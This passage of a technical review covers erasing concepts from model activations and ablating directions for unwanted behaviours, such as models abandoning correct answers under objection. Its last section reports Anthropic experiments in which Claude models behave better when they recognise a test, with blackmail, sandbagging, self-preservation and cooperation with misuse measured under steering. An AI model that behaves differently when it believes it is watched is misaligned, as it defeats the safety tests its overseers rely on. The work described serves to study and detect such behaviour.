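With ρ = 0.99 and K = 2, the right side is 0.72. A method that limits amplification to a factor of two must therefore damage A heavily, leave most of B in place, or do some of each.

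The same geometry affects LEACE. In the tiny networks where A and B point in opposite directions, fitting LEACE to B reduced detection of B to chance and raised the reconstruction error for A from 0.020 to 0.044, about as much as deleting B's direction did. This is consistent with LEACE's guarantee, which doesn't cover A.

### How trained networks suppress an entangled feature

Training the output stage of these networks suppressed B without harming A, and resetting one constant brought much of B back. Samanta and colleagues traced this to the network's last step, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training had pushed B's score below zero, so this step erased the differences between inputs. In all 100 networks where A and B had opposite directions, the presence of B still raised B's score before that step. Resetting the constant raised some of these scores above zero again, and the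 network then detected 35.5% of the inputs containing B, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%. Recovery was almost the same when A and B were at right angles, so training hides features this way whether or not they are entangled.

Other designs gave different results. With a smooth output function that has no cut-off at zero, suppression shrank B's typical output from 0.136 to 0.007, but the detection score stayed at 0.85 because the smaller outputs still ranked the inputs as well as before. In networks with an additional trainable layer, resetting the constant brought detection only to 0.54, compared with 0.79 before suppression, because training had also changed the final stage's input.

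Weakening B inside the network took a different kind of training. The researchers started from the suppressed networks, trained the first stage as well, and applied a loss only to the fifteen other outputs. The length of B's vector in the hidden layer fell from 0.2 to 0.0025. When they repeated the run with B absent from every input, the length stayed at exactly 0.2. Training had shrunk the vector because B was disturbing the reconstruction of the other features. The original training also lowered a linear probe's detection score for B from 0.87 to 0.51, which is about chance. A more flexible predictor based on decision trees still scored 0.72, but adding a little noise to the hidden layer reduced that to chance too.

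B was statistically independent of the other features in this experiment, so it could only interfere with them, whereas gender is correlated with profession in the biographies. Samanta and colleagues note that when the features are correlated, training on the others can reward keeping part of B, so ordinary further training is a poor way to remove gender while a model is learning professions. Their networks are also very small and their features artificial, and nobody has shown that language models suppress features in the same way.

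### Suppressing a feature only where its values are distinctive

The amplification bound does not apply to nonlinear edits, because they can treat different values along the same direction differently. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) proposes a nonlinear edit called attenuation via posterior probabilities. It works on the features of a sparse autoencoder or directly on a model's neurons.

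For each feature, they first estimate how its values are distributed under each concept in a labelled dataset. When a new value x arrives, they compute the probability that it came from the unwanted concept, treating all concepts as equally common:

π(x) = density of x under the unwanted concept / sum of its densities under all concepts

The method then multiplies the value by 1 − π(x), where π(x) is the probability of the erased concept given the value x. Suppose the dataset has four news topics, sport is the concept being erased, and the density of a value of 5 is 0.3 under sport, 0.1 under business and 0.05 under each of the other two. The probability of sport is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so the method reduces the value to 2. It would reduce a value equally common under all four topics by only a quarter. The multiplier lies between 0 and 1, so the method never increases a feature's magnitude.

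Values more than 2.5 standard deviations from the unwanted concept's mean are left unchanged because density estimates are unreliable there. An unusually strong activation can therefore remain, even though it may be the clearest sign of the concept.

Fereidouni and colleagues ran their main tests on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, using five datasets. They suppressed one concept at a time and measured selectivity, the drop in accuracy on that concept minus the average drop on the others. They also recorded the rise in perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. The table shows the results for news topics with an autoencoder of about 65,000 features.

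| Method | Selectivity, neurons | Perplexity rise | Selectivity, autoencoder | Perplexity rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior attenuation | 34.7 points | 0.39 | 60.1 points | 0.23 |
| AURA (one fixed factor per unit) | 11.2 | 2.13 | 57.7 | 0.59 |
| Adaptive dampening | 5.0 | 0.55 | 59.2 | 0.36 |
| Range masking | 8.1 | 1.03 | 58.7 | 0.54 |
| Setting units to zero | 9.6 | 16.91 | 60.2 | 4.76 |

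Posterior attenuation raised perplexity least in all 25 combinations of dataset and representation. AURA was the most selective by accuracy in 14 of the 25, and clearly better than posterior attenuation on emotions (33.6 points against 23.1), but it raised perplexity more. On news topics, much of the gain came from the autoencoder itself, which raised every method to nearly the same selectivity. Setting units to zero was marginally more selective there, but it lowered the model's confidence about evenly across all topics, while posterior attenuation lowered it 44 points more on the unwanted topic than on the others.

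These results provide little evidence of how thoroughly the concept was removed, because Fereidouni and colleagues measured accuracy, confidence and perplexity and did not train new classifiers to look for it. The concepts were also alternatives to one another, such as sport and business. Correlated concepts would cause the method to remove task information. For example, a feature in the toy dataset that responds to nurses and ignores gender would be active for 90% of women and 10% of men. The formula would assign its typical values a 0.9 probability of coming from "woman" and remove nine tenths of the feature, even though it encodes only profession. The published method has no second term that protects the task.

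### When the task label carries the bias

SPLINCE does have such a term, but it may preserve too much. If someone wants to remove the link between gender and profession, a method that keeps the covariance with profession fixed may also keep that bias. Samanta and colleagues note more generally in an appendix that preserving all of a feature may preserve information about anything that depends on it.

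Linear guardedness partly addresses this. SPLINCE gives women and men the same average vector, so every linear score has the same average for both. Decisions can still be very unequal, though. In the toy dataset, a classifier that uses the sign of t labels 90% of the women and 10% of the men as nurses, as in the original data. Those labels are correct here, but if y recorded past hiring decisions that favoured men, the classifier would reproduce that favouritism just as accurately.

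The same is true of LEACE, and by the refitting theorem the two methods cannot differ once the final layer is refitted without a penalty. This effect already appeared with LEACE on the biographies, where retraining the profession classifier widened the accuracy gap between women and men again. Avoiding that outcome requires changing the labels or the classifier, because a different projection with the same kernel (the set of vectors it sends to zero) won't help.

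The complaint applies to SPLINCE in particular when later layers stay frozen. After SPLINCE, the first coordinate is positive for every nurse and negative for every professor. A later layer that learned to treat positive values of this coordinate as "woman" will now treat all nurses as women and all professors as men, including the tenth of nurses who are men and the tenth of professors who are women, whose gender the original vectors encoded correctly. This follows from the second constraint, which preserves the gender coordinate's covariance of 0.8 with profession, even though that covariance existed only because most nurses in the data are women. LEACE instead sets the coordinate to zero for everyone.

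One way to avoid the problem is to estimate the task covariance on data in which each profession has equal numbers of men and women, while still estimating the gender covariance on the real data. The task vector in the toy dataset then becomes (0, 1) instead of (0.8, 1), and the SPLINCE formula gives (0, t), the same result as LEACE. This removes the stereotype from the first coordinate, but it also removes the larger profession signal that was the reason for using SPLINCE. With real activations, some of that advantage might remain, because profession can also be correlated with coordinates unrelated to gender.

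## Projecting out the direction behind an unwanted behaviour

Stopping a chat model from giving in to mistaken objections requires changing what the model does, whereas erasing gender from a biography succeeds when classifiers can no longer predict gender. The usual procedure is to find a direction that separates conversations with the behaviour from those without it, apply directional ablation while the model runs, and count how often the behaviour still occurs. This procedure became widely known through work in 2024 on why chat models refuse requests.

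### Giving up a correct answer

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, looked for a direction behind capitulation, in which a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They tested eight open chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, five from the Qwen2.5 family and three from Llama 3.

Each model answered trivia questions from memory, received an objection and answered again. There were four types of objection, each with five wordings: simple doubt, a claim of expertise, disappointment, and an appeal to what other people think. Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from Anthropic, graded the answers. A correct first answer counted as a flip if it became wrong and a hold if it stayed correct. If the model withdrew its answer without committing to another, this counted separately as an abandonment.

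### A test before the ablation

They recorded each model's activation at the last token before its second answer. Some questions are easier to flip than others, so a difference of means over all conversations could end up separating hard questions from easy ones. To avoid this, they used only questions that had produced both flips and holds, and compared the two within each question:

direction = average over questions of (mean activation on flips − mean activation on holds)

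Before ablating a direction, they checked how well it predicted flips on new questions. They left out one question at a time, refitted the direction on the others and measured how far each conversation about the omitted question lay along it. The score is the chance that a flip lies further along the direction than a hold, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A direction passed if its score was at least 0.70 and exceeded the average score with shuffled labels by two standard deviations. They set both conditions before collecting any data.

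A direction needs to be tested on questions that weren't used to fit it. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, fitted a direction to 52 conversations with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It scored 0.81 on those conversations but only 0.53 on questions left out of the fit. With 1,536 dimensions and 52 examples, a difference of means can separate the examples it was computed from under almost any labelling.

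The table shows the results of the larger study. "Repairs" are wrong first answers that became correct after an objection.

| Model | Flips | Repairs | Direction's score | Shuffled-label threshold | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 17.9% | 3.6% | 0.678 | 0.686 | Fail |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.0% | 7.9% | 0.632 | 0.580 | Fail |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 23.7% | 13.3% | 0.617 | 0.572 | Fail |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.3% | 19.4% | 0.778 | 0.574 | Pass |
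| Qwen2.5 14B | 15.1% | 22.9% | 0.720 | 0.618 | Pass |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.6% | 9.7% | 0.569 | 0.559 | Fail |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.2% | 17.8% | 0.655 | 0.603 | Fail |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9% | 33.3% | 0.710 | 0.602 | Pass |

No model below 7B passed. The same procedure perfectly distinguished prompts with an objection from prompts without one in all eight models, so it can find a direction that exists, though that distinction is far easier. The scores jump between 3B and 7B in Qwen but rise gradually in Llama. Meta made the two smaller Llama models by pruning the 8B one and training them on the outputs of larger models, so they are not independent evidence about size. The 14B model may have scored below the 7B one because it rarely flipped, which left fewer questions for fitting the direction. Each score is the best across a model's layers, which makes it slightly too high. This matters most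 for Llama 8B, which barely passed.

The two families also responded to different objections. In Qwen 7B, 49 questions flipped under simple doubt but not under the emotional appeal, and 15 did the reverse. In Llama 8B the numbers were 19 and 45. Each question appeared only once with each type of objection, so a flip and a hold on the same question always involved different wording, and the direction computed from their difference of means partly reflects that wording. As a check, Aamir and Bin Adil computed a separate direction for each type of objection. These directions all had positive cosines with one another, between 0.10 and 0.50 in Qwen 7B, so they share something besides the wording.

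### Ablating the capitulation direction

Aamir and Bin Adil removed the direction at three points in every layer and tested the altered model on questions they had not used to fit the direction. The ablation also affected the first answer, so they compared flips only on questions the model answered correctly both with and without the ablation.

This restriction matters because ablation can lower the flip rate without making the model firmer. Suppose an unaltered model answers 100 questions correctly and then flips on 20. If ablation made it get 10 of those 20 wrong at the outset, it would flip on 10 of the remaining 90, and its flip rate would fall from 20% to 11%. On the 90 questions that both versions answer correctly, the rate is 11% for each. However, the restriction also hides any damage that the ablation does to the first answers.

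| Model | Direction's score | Flips before ablation | Change (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 (failed) | 24.0% | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |

Ablation prevented about a quarter of the flips in Qwen 7B. Abandonments also fell slightly, from 2.0% to 1.5%, so vaguer replies do not explain the drop in flips.

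Qwen 1.5B served as the negative control. Its direction had failed the test, so ablating that direction should have had no effect unless ablation disturbs behaviour in general. The measured change was close to zero, but the interval includes a drop of 4.8 points, so the control does not rule out an effect as large as the one in Qwen 7B. Ablating random directions in Qwen 7B would have been a more direct control.

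The result for Llama 8B is clearer, since its interval excludes a drop of that size. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the further a direction is above the 0.70 threshold, the more likely its removal is to change behaviour, but three models from two families are weak evidence. Their plan also required ablating the direction in a fourth model, Qwen 14B, because it had passed the threshold, but they postponed the run to save money. They predict that it would show no effect.

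A model is sometimes right to give way to an objection. After an objection, Qwen 7B corrected 19.4% of its wrong answers and reversed its correct ones at about the same rate. Fein and colleagues found that removing agreement from reward models also reduced agreement with users who were right. The ablation experiment counted only conversations that began with a correct answer, so it does not show whether ablation made Qwen 7B worse at correcting itself.

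### Five measurement hazards

Aamir and Bin Adil describe five measurement details that could have changed their conclusions. Numerical precision may be the most serious for an effect this small. With the same model and prompts, switching from 32-bit arithmetic to either of two common 16-bit formats changed 10% to 12% of the verdicts. They therefore ran everything in 32-bit arithmetic, which limited them to models of about 14 billion parameters.

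The result also depends on what counts as a failure. In Qwen 1.5B, simple doubt caused significantly more flips than emotional appeals did. When abandonments are counted as well, emotional appeals caused more failures, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Many replies were wrongly counted as abandonments. Some wordings didn't explicitly ask the model to reconsider, and models then replied to the framing of the objection. For instance, a model told that its friends disagreed might say that it had no friends. Such replies made up 50% to 99% of the raw abandonment verdicts, depending on the model.

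Ablation requires a program that can alter activations during generation. With that program, Llama 8B fell into repetitive loops in 13% of conversations, compared with less than 1% with the ordinary program. The loops were equally common with and without the ablation, so they do not explain the missing effect, but the model was behaving unusually during the test.

The last hazard arose when Aamir and Bin Adil searched the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. As in the main test, they first required each head to beat its own shuffled scores by two standard deviations. Some heads' shuffled scores varied so much that this threshold was almost unreachable. The best head in Qwen 7B scored 0.840 and failed against a threshold of 0.924, even though the highest score among all 784 heads exceeded 0.821 in only 5% of shuffles. They recommend using only the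 comparison with the highest shuffled score across all heads, which already accounts for searching 784 of them.

Their grader adds uncertainty. It agreed with one of the two researchers on 81% of 200 sampled answers, all from two of the smallest models.

### Derailing in Llama 3.3 70B

Jalal-Kamali obtained a much larger effect with a similar procedure. The prompts were short requests whose obvious reply might clash with a model's values, such as a request for help comforting a bereaved friend. A response derails if it asks for clarification, goes off task, or otherwise doesn't clearly comply, refuse or offer an alternative. Llama 3.3 70B derailed on 42 of the 100 prompts, each time by asking a clarifying question.

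The direction was the difference between the mean activations on derailing prompts and on other prompts, taken at layer 40 just before the response. Jalal-Kamali fitted it on half of the prompts and tested the effect of ablating it at all 80 layers on the other half, then swapped the halves.

| Test half | Derailments before | Stopped | Began | Derailments after | After random ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
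| First | 21 of 50 | 14 | 2 | 9 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| Second | 23 of 50 | 18 | 0 | 5 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

The random ablation altered the text of 42 and 44 of the 50 responses, so it disturbed the model without changing how often it derailed. The directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82, which suggests they capture the same property. They also predicted derailments in the test halves with scores of 0.89 and 0.96, well above the 0.778 in Qwen 7B. The larger effect therefore fits the pattern Aamir and Bin Adil propose.

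The high scores may partly reflect the prompts, and this direction may encode how ambiguous a request is, because Jalal-Kamali compared different prompts, whereas the capitulation study compared different outcomes on the same question. A probe on the activations of Llama 3.2 1B, which wrote none of the responses, predicted derailments with 72% balanced accuracy, compared with 87% for a probe on the 70B model. Fewer derailments are not necessarily an improvement, because a clarifying question can be the best reply to a vague request, and the judges labelled the type of response, not its quality.

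### Why one layer is often not enough

Jalal-Kamali ablated the direction at all 80 layers because later layers can add a removed component back. Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the direction is (1, 0), so ablation leaves (0, 4). If the next layer adds half of the second number to the first, the activation becomes (2, 4), which restores most of the component. Ablating again after that layer returns the activation to (0, 4). A later layer can restore the component whenever the remaining numbers still carry information related to the behaviour.

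Repeating the ablation at later layers removes only the layer-40 direction, so it may achieve little if those layers represent the behaviour along another direction. *LEACE* avoids this problem by fitting layer by layer.

Other parts of the network can also compensate for a removal. Some attention heads contribute little until others stop working. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds these backups by removing a set of heads and looking for others whose importance then rises. Its method identified the known backups with a score of about 0.94 after removing the heads those backups replace, but only 0.40 after removing other heads that were equally important to the task. The backups therefore respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general.

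Normalisation, which rescales each activation to a standard size before it enters a layer, causes a simpler form of compensation. Scaled to length one, (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). Ablating the first number gives (0, 4), which scales to (0, 1). The second number ends up a quarter larger than it would have been without the ablation, although the ablation changed only the first. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites earlier work that attributes part of the observed recovery to this rescaling.

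The information can also spread before anyone intervenes. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied image classifiers that rely on misleading cues, such as a water background when identifying a water bird. They ran a classifier on an image with the cue and on a matched image without it. At one layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the cue's position with those from the second image, and measured how much of the cue's effect disappeared:

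withdrawability = (score with cue − score after replacement) / (score with cue − score without cue)

If the score for the predicted class is 8 with the cue and 5 without it, an early replacement that lowers the score to 5.3 removes 90% of the cue's effect, so its withdrawability is 0.9. A late replacement that lowers it only to 7.7 has a withdrawability of 0.1, because by then other positions carry the cue's influence. In 86% to 93% of cases, withdrawability fell to a low level and stayed there, typically starting 57% to 66% of the way through the network. Some loss is unavoidable in a transformer that bases its decision on a separate summary token, because the replacement is not applied to that token.

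Wang and Lu describe this as a classifier continuing to rely on a cue after its removal. But the removal affects only one region of the activations, and a classifier that never receives the cue can't rely on it. Still, the choice of layer made a practical difference. They trained a module to choose a layer for each image and reconstruct the activations there as if the cue were absent. On bird images, this raised accuracy on the hardest group, such as water birds on land, from 75.8% to 93.8%. Applying the same correction at the best single layer for all images reached 91.4%. The method requires the cue's location, which is much easier to specify for a background than for a tendency to capitulate.

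### Readable information that the model may not use

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, examined this difference by training two-layer transformers to continue sequences of nested brackets, a task with known rules. To choose the right closing bracket, a model must find the most recent bracket that is still open. Probes recovered the nesting depth and the distance between brackets in the nesting structure, but imprecisely. Their estimates had correlations of 0.67 and 0.35, respectively, with the true values.

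Removing this information barely affected accuracy on pairs of brackets at least ten positions apart. Ablating the depth directions had no effect in models trained on harder versions of the task. Ablating eight of 64 dimensions lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when they were aligned with the distance probe and by 48.5 points when they were random. Blocking the model's attention to the matching opening bracket lowered accuracy by 96.7 points, compared with 1.4 points for a random position.

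Sharma and colleagues conclude that behaviour depends far more on attention to the matching bracket than on the directions that probes find. Two of their tests complicate this conclusion. When they removed the probe-aligned dimensions from the vectors that determine where attention goes, attention to the matching bracket fell by at least 0.78 from a level near 1, so the model does use something in those dimensions. They also ablated the direction that encodes the open bracket itself. The task requires this information, yet ablating it had much less effect than blocking attention. The probes use activations from the final layer, after the model has finished searching for the matching bracket, so removing information there would come too late to disrupt the search.

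An ablation can also have no effect because it leaves the information in place. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which the activation is (y, y), where y is the information of interest, and a probe reads the first number. Ablation changes the activation to (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new one can read y from the second number. If the model uses the first number, its performance collapses, and if it uses the second, its performance doesn't change. Neither result shows whether the model needs y, because the activation still contains it.

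Jiang found the same pattern in small networks trained to track a running state, such as whether a binary sequence so far contains an odd number of ones. In every case tested, a probe refitted after the ablation matched the original probe's accuracy. Gender in the biographies likewise stayed readable after one round of INLP. Jiang then used INLP to keep removing probe directions, in most cases until new probes were near chance or the removal reached its limit of 100 of the 128 dimensions. On two of the tasks, removing one direction had lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing the larger subspaces eliminated between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while removing random subspaces of the same size eliminated at most 4%.

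In the remaining combination, one trained network kept its full performance after the accuracy of new probes had fallen to chance. This is Jiang's best evidence that a model did not depend on the linearly readable information, though nonlinear traces could have survived. In Jiang's test of bracket depth, removing 32 dimensions reduced a transformer's accuracy above chance by 83%. Jiang's networks had to output the depth itself, so this result does not contradict Sharma and colleagues.

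Other studies show why it matters to check that ablation removed the information. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), probes could read many variables from networks that solve Sudoku and mazes, but ablating the probe directions often had no more effect than ablating random ones. Jiang's objection applies to this result unless new probes also failed to read the variables after ablation. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) is more cautious. It draws no conclusion about whether the model used the information, because a new probe could still read it fully after an ablation that did not change behaviour.

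A large effect on a probe can also be misleading. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), ablating the sparse-autoencoder features most closely aligned with a truth probe strongly shifted the probe's reading. But it affected the model's answers much less than ablating features that the model also used. Even the more effective ablation mostly changed "True" to "False" regardless of the facts, which biased the model without making it more accurate.

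The lack of a clear effect in Qwen 1.5B could mean that the model doesn't use the direction. It could also mean that the fitted direction is a poor estimate of one the model does use, so ablation leaves most of the true direction in place. A low score on new questions fits either explanation. Refitting a probe on the ablated activations would at least show whether the information had survived, but neither Aamir and Bin Adil nor Jalal-Kamali reports this check.

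## Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude models

Developers test a chat model before release partly by placing it in situations where it could do harm. If the model recognises a test and behaves better because of it, the results make it look safer than it is. Testers therefore try to suppress evaluation awareness, the model's representation that it is being tested, and see whether its behaviour gets worse. They do this only during testing, and users receive the unaltered model.

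In the capitulation study, the direction represented the unwanted behaviour itself, so fewer flips meant the intervention had worked. Suppressing evaluation awareness has no such measure of success, because more misbehaviour could reflect either how the model acts when it doesn't recognise a test or damage caused by the intervention.

### A model whose ordinary behaviour is known

Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, avoided this problem by creating the difference in behaviour themselves. They trained a model to write Python type hints (optional notes on what kind of value a variable holds) more often under test than in ordinary use. They first trained it on documents that described this habit and explained that a particular cue always meant a test. Then they had it write code in test settings and trained it further on the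 answers that contained type hints.

Steering made the model write code as it did in ordinary use, even when the cue was present. Hua and colleagues had computed the steering vector from the model before this extra training, so they had not fitted it to the behaviour it suppressed. This matters because testers of a real model don't know in advance which behaviours depend on recognising a test.

The experiment shows that the method can work under favourable conditions. Hua and colleagues knew how their model behaved in ordinary use and could compare the steered model's behaviour with that. Type hints are also harmless, and a model can decide whether to write them without judging whether a request is dangerous. In safety tests, however, the features that make a request look like a test may also make it look harmful.

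### Four vectors in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6, a safety and capability report published with the model in February 2026, describes a similar experiment on a commercial model. The researchers computed four vectors, each from the difference in activations between prompts that suggest a test or fiction and prompts that suggest a real situation.

| Vector | Prompts compared |
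|---|---|
| Evaluation Awareness | Pairs of system prompts from Hua and colleagues that indicate a test or ordinary use, averaged |
| Evaluation Awareness (HA) | The same system prompts followed by a generic user message, with activations from the last token |
| Testing vs. Conversation | "The Assistant is an AI undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user." / "The Assistant is an AI having a conversation with a user." |
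| Fiction vs. Real | "The following is a fictional scenario." / "The following is a real scenario." |

The "Testing vs. Conversation" prompts differ both in whether there is a test and in whether the conversation is simulated, and a simulated user can't be harmed. Subtracting the vector could therefore change behaviour by making the user seem real, even if it didn't affect the representation of being tested.

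The random controls came from the same procedure, applied to pairs of sentences such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". The sentences in each pair have a similar structure but nothing to do with tests or safety, so the controls show the effect of steering with an ordinary difference in meaning.

The researchers took the vectors from the residual stream at every layer. With h for the activation at a layer and d for the difference between the prompts at that layer, the intervention is

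h′ = h − 0.1·c·d

The constant c is the same for all layers. Anthropic chose it so that a strength of 1 corresponds to the average length of an activation in the middle layer. Anthropic used a strength of 0.1, which was roughly the highest that kept degenerate or otherwise strange outputs at negligible levels. Because this strength was chosen to limit damage to the output, it may not be enough to remove evaluation awareness.

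A strength of 0.1 may also be a larger intervention than it seems, because subtractions at successive layers add up in the residual stream. If the vectors at ten successive layers pointed in the same direction and the network did not compensate, the total change would reach the length of a typical middle-layer activation.

### Misbehaviour rose mainly in one kind of test

The broadest test was an automated behavioural audit, in which another AI model plays the user in many scenarios and the transcripts are scored for misaligned behaviour. Only suppressing the "Testing vs. Conversation" vector had a clear effect. Opus 4.6 mentioned less often that it was being tested, and its misaligned behaviour increased moderately. The other three vectors and the random controls had much smaller effects on both.

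Cooperation with human misuse and with harmful system prompts increased the most, while self-preservation, power-seeking and unprompted deception of users rose less. Overall, the steered model misbehaved more than the unsteered Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but less than the unsteered Sonnet 4.5. Steering moved the model from one end of the range of recent Anthropic models towards the other, which is a large enough change to matter when choosing between models, although Anthropic calls the increase modest.

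Results on other tests hardly changed. In three scenarios where the model could sabotage research, frame someone for a crime or commit blackmail, its rate of misbehaviour stayed near zero with every vector. Its rates of sycophancy and of helping a developer mislead a user also stayed near zero.

Anthropic also looked for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test of ability. A model might hide knowledge of biology, for example, if showing it could lead to tighter restrictions. The researchers used the laboratory protocol and molecular cloning tasks from LAB-Bench, a multiple-choice test of practical biology knowledge. They suppressed the evaluation-awareness vectors and, separately, vectors associated with refusing requests. Neither intervention changed the scores significantly.

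This is evidence against sandbagging on those two tasks, and it suggests that the steering did little damage to the knowledge they require. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic's separate, formal tests of dangerous capabilities, which a model would have more reason to fail.

### Stated and unstated awareness

A model can represent a conversation as a test without writing that it is one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model released only to selected partners in April, distinguishes stated from unstated awareness. Awareness is stated if the model's answer or written reasoning mentions a test, and unstated if neither does but an analysis of the activations indicates that the model represents the situation as a test.

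For Opus 4.6, the researchers measured unstated awareness of being tested in the blackmail scenario, one of their less realistic tests. They took activations at 50 random tokens in each response and gave them to an activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's activations in words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether each description mentioned awareness of being tested. The researchers counted a response as aware if at least one of its 50 descriptions mentioned it.

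By this measure, unstated awareness was very common in the unsteered model. Suppressing "Testing vs. Conversation" nearly eliminated stated awareness, but unstated awareness remained fairly high despite a substantial drop. A tester who read only the text would have concluded that the suppression had worked almost completely.

The counting rule probably exaggerates how much awareness remained. If the oracle wrongly reported awareness at 1% of tokens, and these errors were independent, it would mark 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%, of unaware responses as aware. The rule can also hide progress. If steering cut the share of tokens that indicate awareness from 10% to 3%, the share of responses counted as aware would fall only from 99% to 78%. The average number of such tokens per response would be more informative.

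Some awareness should still survive, because steering with a fixed vector preserves the differences between inputs at the steered layer. Stated awareness may disappear more easily because it depends on the model choosing a particular sentence, which a moderate shift can make unlikely.

The steered model did not resort to blackmail, but this result is less reassuring because its activations often still indicated awareness of being tested. The experiment therefore doesn't show what Opus 4.6 would do if it believed the scenario was real.

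### How often a model recognises a test

Anthropic measured evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview across the automated audits. The researchers first removed scenarios that openly mentioned testing or monitoring. They then applied an activation verbalizer, another tool that describes activations in words, at the start of each model turn, where the model often stores information about the reply it is about to write.

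The model showed no evaluation awareness, stated or unstated, in 83.0% of its turns. It showed awareness in 7.6%, mostly unstated, and the remaining 9.4% were ambiguous. In about 2,700 turns from internal coding sessions, the same method found unstated awareness in only seven (0.3%) and no stated awareness. The verbalizer therefore rarely reports a test when there is none, at least in routine programming. Anthropic cautions that the rate could be higher in real, higher-stakes conversations, which would be a fairer comparison for many of the audits.

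Evaluation awareness was most common in scenarios about self-preservation, agents with a lot of autonomy in high-stakes settings, and discovering unethical or dangerous information during an ordinary task. In one example, the model played a virtual assistant at a credit union. A user asked to add a beneficiary to their accounts and hinted at suicidal thoughts. In its written reasoning, the model treated the user as a person in distress, and it offered crisis-line details. But the verbalizer's descriptions of its activations referred to an AI safety test and a scoring rubric.

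The verbalizer's descriptions are hard to verify. As a check, the researchers built a probe from the difference in mean activations between prompts that called a situation a test and prompts that described the same situation without calling it one. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, though both flagged some of the same transcripts. The steering vectors come from a similar contrast, so if such directions measure awareness poorly, subtracting them may not suppress it well.

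Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes an older technique, used on Claude Opus 4.5, that needs no access to activations. The researchers had the model write the user's next message in a test transcript. It sometimes wrote that the conversation was a test, and in rare cases it wrote instructions for grading the transcript. This shows that the model associates such transcripts with testing, but not whether the association affected its earlier answers.

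Reading activations matters more if written reasoning is incomplete. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of the report on a later model, argues that monitoring written reasoning misses whatever the model doesn't write down, and that the report underestimates evaluation awareness. It also objects that most of the evaluators are from the same model family as the model they evaluate, so they may share its assumptions. In the steering experiments, shared assumptions would distort the absolute rates of misbehaviour more than the comparison between steered and unsteered versions, because the same kind of grader scores both.

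### The same experiment on other Claude models

Anthropic had run earlier versions of the steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The table compares the three experiments whose interventions are described in the most detail.

| Model | Vectors suppressed | Layers and strength | Misbehaviour in audits | Random controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | The four used later for Opus 4.6, plus sparse-autoencoder features | Middle layer, 0.25 | Modest rise with most vectors | Similar effect, but weaker |
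| Opus 4.6 | Four contrastive vectors | All layers, 0.1 | Moderate rise with one vector | Much smaller effect |
| Mythos Preview (early version) | Three contrastive vectors from generated prompts | All layers, 0.1 | Moderate rise with all three | Modest or no significant effect |

In Sonnet 4.5, suppression reduced stated awareness and moderately increased misbehaviour. The effect on misbehaviour was weaker in Opus 4.5, and Anthropic infers that evaluation awareness is less salient to that model. The comparison is approximate because the vectors and tests differed.

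The difference may come from training. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 partly on artificial scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, much like those in its safety tests, and dropped such scenarios for Opus 4.5. A model trained on them could learn to behave well specifically when a situation looks like a test. Yet Opus 4.5 ended up mentioning tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5 did, so the change in training may have made its behaviour depend less on recognising tests without making it recognise them less often.

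The controls, which were randomly chosen sparse autoencoder features, had a larger effect in Opus 4.5 than in the later experiments. Suppressing them also increased misbehaviour, though less than suppressing the awareness vectors did. Anthropic concludes that some of the increase, but probably not all, came from pushing the activations outside their usual range. The researchers found no new kinds of extreme misbehaviour in the transcripts, and the model did the same slightly concerning things as before, somewhat more often.

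The narrower tests of Opus 4.5 gave mixed results. Several vectors made blackmail slightly more frequent and random features did not, which is the clearest sign in that experiment of an effect specific to evaluation awareness. In the test of whether the model would help a developer mislead a user, some vectors made it less willing to reveal the developer's instructions, though it did not start giving harmful advice. The model also became less firm with users who were convinced of impossible things. Some other vectors improved its behaviour, and random features sometimes changed the scores on these tests by as much as the awareness vectors did.

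For Mythos Preview, an automated process wrote the prompt pairs used to produce three steering vectors. The first came from comparing situations in which an AI agent does and does not recognise a test, the second from comparing prompts in which someone does and does not monitor the agent's outputs, and the third from prompts about an agent that behaves differently when observed. Steering with each vector reduced the model's stated awareness of being evaluated and increased misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse, but the steered model still misbehaved less than unsteered Opus 4.6.

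Average deception scores also rose slightly. Anthropic found that the rise came from small changes in the graders' ratings, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 even after steering. The experiment used an early version of Mythos Preview, so the released model might respond differently.

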